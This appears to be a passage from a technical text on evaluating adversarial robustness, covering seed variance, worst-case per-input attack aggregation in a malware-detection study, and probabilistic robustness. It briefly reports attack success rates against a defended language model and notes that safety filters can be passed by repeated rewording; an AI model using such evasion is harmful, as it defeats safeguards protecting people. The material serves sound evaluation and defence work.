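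The number of training runs a comparison needs depends on this spread. Suppose the true improvement is 5 points and the standard deviation is 6. Researchers would have to train about 12 networks with each method for the difference between the two averages to be twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 28.9, they would need about 268. Comparing median radii, or certified shares at a distance where the share changes less steeply, might require far fewer.

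A company that deploys one network has a different concern, which is whether a lucky seed will also do well on other inputs. Each certificate applies to one network and one input, so a lucky seed does not make it less valid. On MNIST, networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. On the Mars images the correlations were weaker, perhaps because the networks differed less and chance differences between the halves counted for more. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed after verification because it treats the seed as a setting to tune. Choosing the seed on one set of images and reporting the result on another would avoid most of the selection bias.

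### Luck in the attack

Attacks often make random choices too. Chen and colleagues ran several configurations of an attack on a defended language model, using the same 50 prompts and three seeds each time. One configuration succeeded on 42% of the prompts with the first seed, 82% with the second and 4% with the third. An evaluator who used only the third seed might have reported a robust accuracy of 96%, compared with 18% with the second.

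All three runs attacked the same defended model, so its true robust accuracy was the same in each. The mean success rate of 42.7% describes a typical run of the attack, not the worst case. The defence fails on a prompt if any run succeeds on it, so the three runs together succeeded on at least 82% of prompts and possibly all of them. Chen and colleagues' strongest configuration succeeded on 98%, 100% and 100%.

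A new training seed produces a new system with its own radii, so the mean and spread over training seeds describe what the training method tends to produce. A new attack seed only repeats the search on the same system, so the evaluator should keep the smallest successful perturbation found for each input in any run, and report the separate runs to show how much the search depended on the attack seed. Consistent results across runs are not enough to show that an attack is strong, because a weak attack can fail every time.

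### The strongest attack for each file

The same rule applies to different kinds of attack. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) tested 37 configurations of a three-stage malware detection system in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. The first stage looks for byte patterns from known malware, the second uses a model to examine the file without running it, and the third uses a model to examine the file's behaviour in an emulator. They set each configuration's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless programs.

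They altered 700 malicious files without breaking the programs, by adding bytes at the end or inserting sections copied from harmless software. Their worst-case detection rate is the share of files that the system still detects no matter which of the attacks available to a given attacker is used.

To see how this differs from averaging, suppose evaluators try three attacks on ten files. Against system A, the first attack succeeds on files 1 to 3, the second on files 4 to 6, and the third on files 7 and 8. Against system B, all three succeed on files 1 to 3 and no others.

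| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection rate over the attacks | 73% | 70% |
| Detection rate against the strongest single attack | 70% | 70% |
| Detection rate with the strongest attack for each file | 20% | 70% |

A does slightly better on average, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each file evades A on eight files and B on only three. This assumes the attacker can learn which attack works, for instance by submitting several versions of the file. For an attacker with a single attempt and no feedback, the average may be closer to the actual risk.

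In the real tests, the standard configuration was the most robust against nearly all attackers, but it took at least four seconds per file on average. The others were about ten times faster because their second stage could classify a file as harmless without sending it to the emulator. The configuration that was quickest to train caught about 96% of unaltered malware but was in the least robust group, so a ranking by ordinary detection rate would not have shown its weakness.

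The result also depends on which attackers the evaluators include. In the standard configuration, the first stage stopped about 75% of attacks when the attackers did not know its byte patterns, but only about 25% when they did. Adding attacks to the set can lower the worst-case detection rate but never raise it, so a fair comparison must test every system against an equally thorough set.

Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that even their worst-case rates are upper bounds on robustness. They attacked the early stages, or a substitute for them, and then tested the resulting files on the whole system, because waiting for the emulator after every attempt would have taken too long. None of their attacks targeted the third stage. With 700 files, sampling error can also reach nearly 4 points in either direction, so small differences between the 37 configurations may not hold for other malware.

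### Probabilistic robustness

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions of robustness are too strong for practical networks to satisfy or for anyone to verify. They say a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable if nobody is trying to cause an error. They propose probabilistic robustness instead, which considers random pairs of realistic inputs that are at most a stated distance apart and requires the network's outputs to be similarly close for nearly all such pairs.

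*Probabilistically Robust Learning*, a 2022 conference paper included in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), describes training against worst-case perturbations as overly conservative and ordinary training as accurate but brittle. As a compromise, it proposes requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them.

One can define a radius in the same way, as the largest distance at which the share of perturbations that cause failure stays below a tolerated level. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding exactly whether a network meets such a standard is PP-complete. Solving a problem in PP means, in effect, deciding whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities have some property, and PP contains every problem in NP. Computing an exact answer is therefore no easier in the worst case than computing an exact worst-case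 radius. But random sampling can approximate the answer with a controlled error, in time polynomial in the network's size.

Sampling also works on a hidden detector. If none of 299 random perturbations of an input causes an error that the detector accepts, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such perturbations would. This holds for any detector that does not remember earlier queries.

A probabilistic radius can overstate robustness because attackers don't choose perturbations at random. In the earlier example of a detector with a small gap in the plane, the gap never makes up more than about 0.5% of the area within reach. A probabilistic radius that tolerates 1% is therefore unaffected by the gap and comes out above 2.24, even though an attacker who finds the gap needs to move only 1.2.

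*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that adding random perturbations during training improves probabilistic robustness but leaves worst-case robustness close to zero. A developer who reported only probabilistic robustness could therefore present a network as a success even though it fails against almost any competent attack.

Mangal and colleagues avoid this objection by limiting their proposal to settings without an attacker. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) similarly describes the worst case as one end of a spectrum, with less conservative measures that may be more relevant to everyday operation. For a camera that reads dirty road signs, the failure rate under realistic dirt seems more useful than the distance to one contrived failure. But a low failure rate under random changes gives little assurance about a safety filter, because the people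 it is meant to stop can keep rewording a request until it passes.
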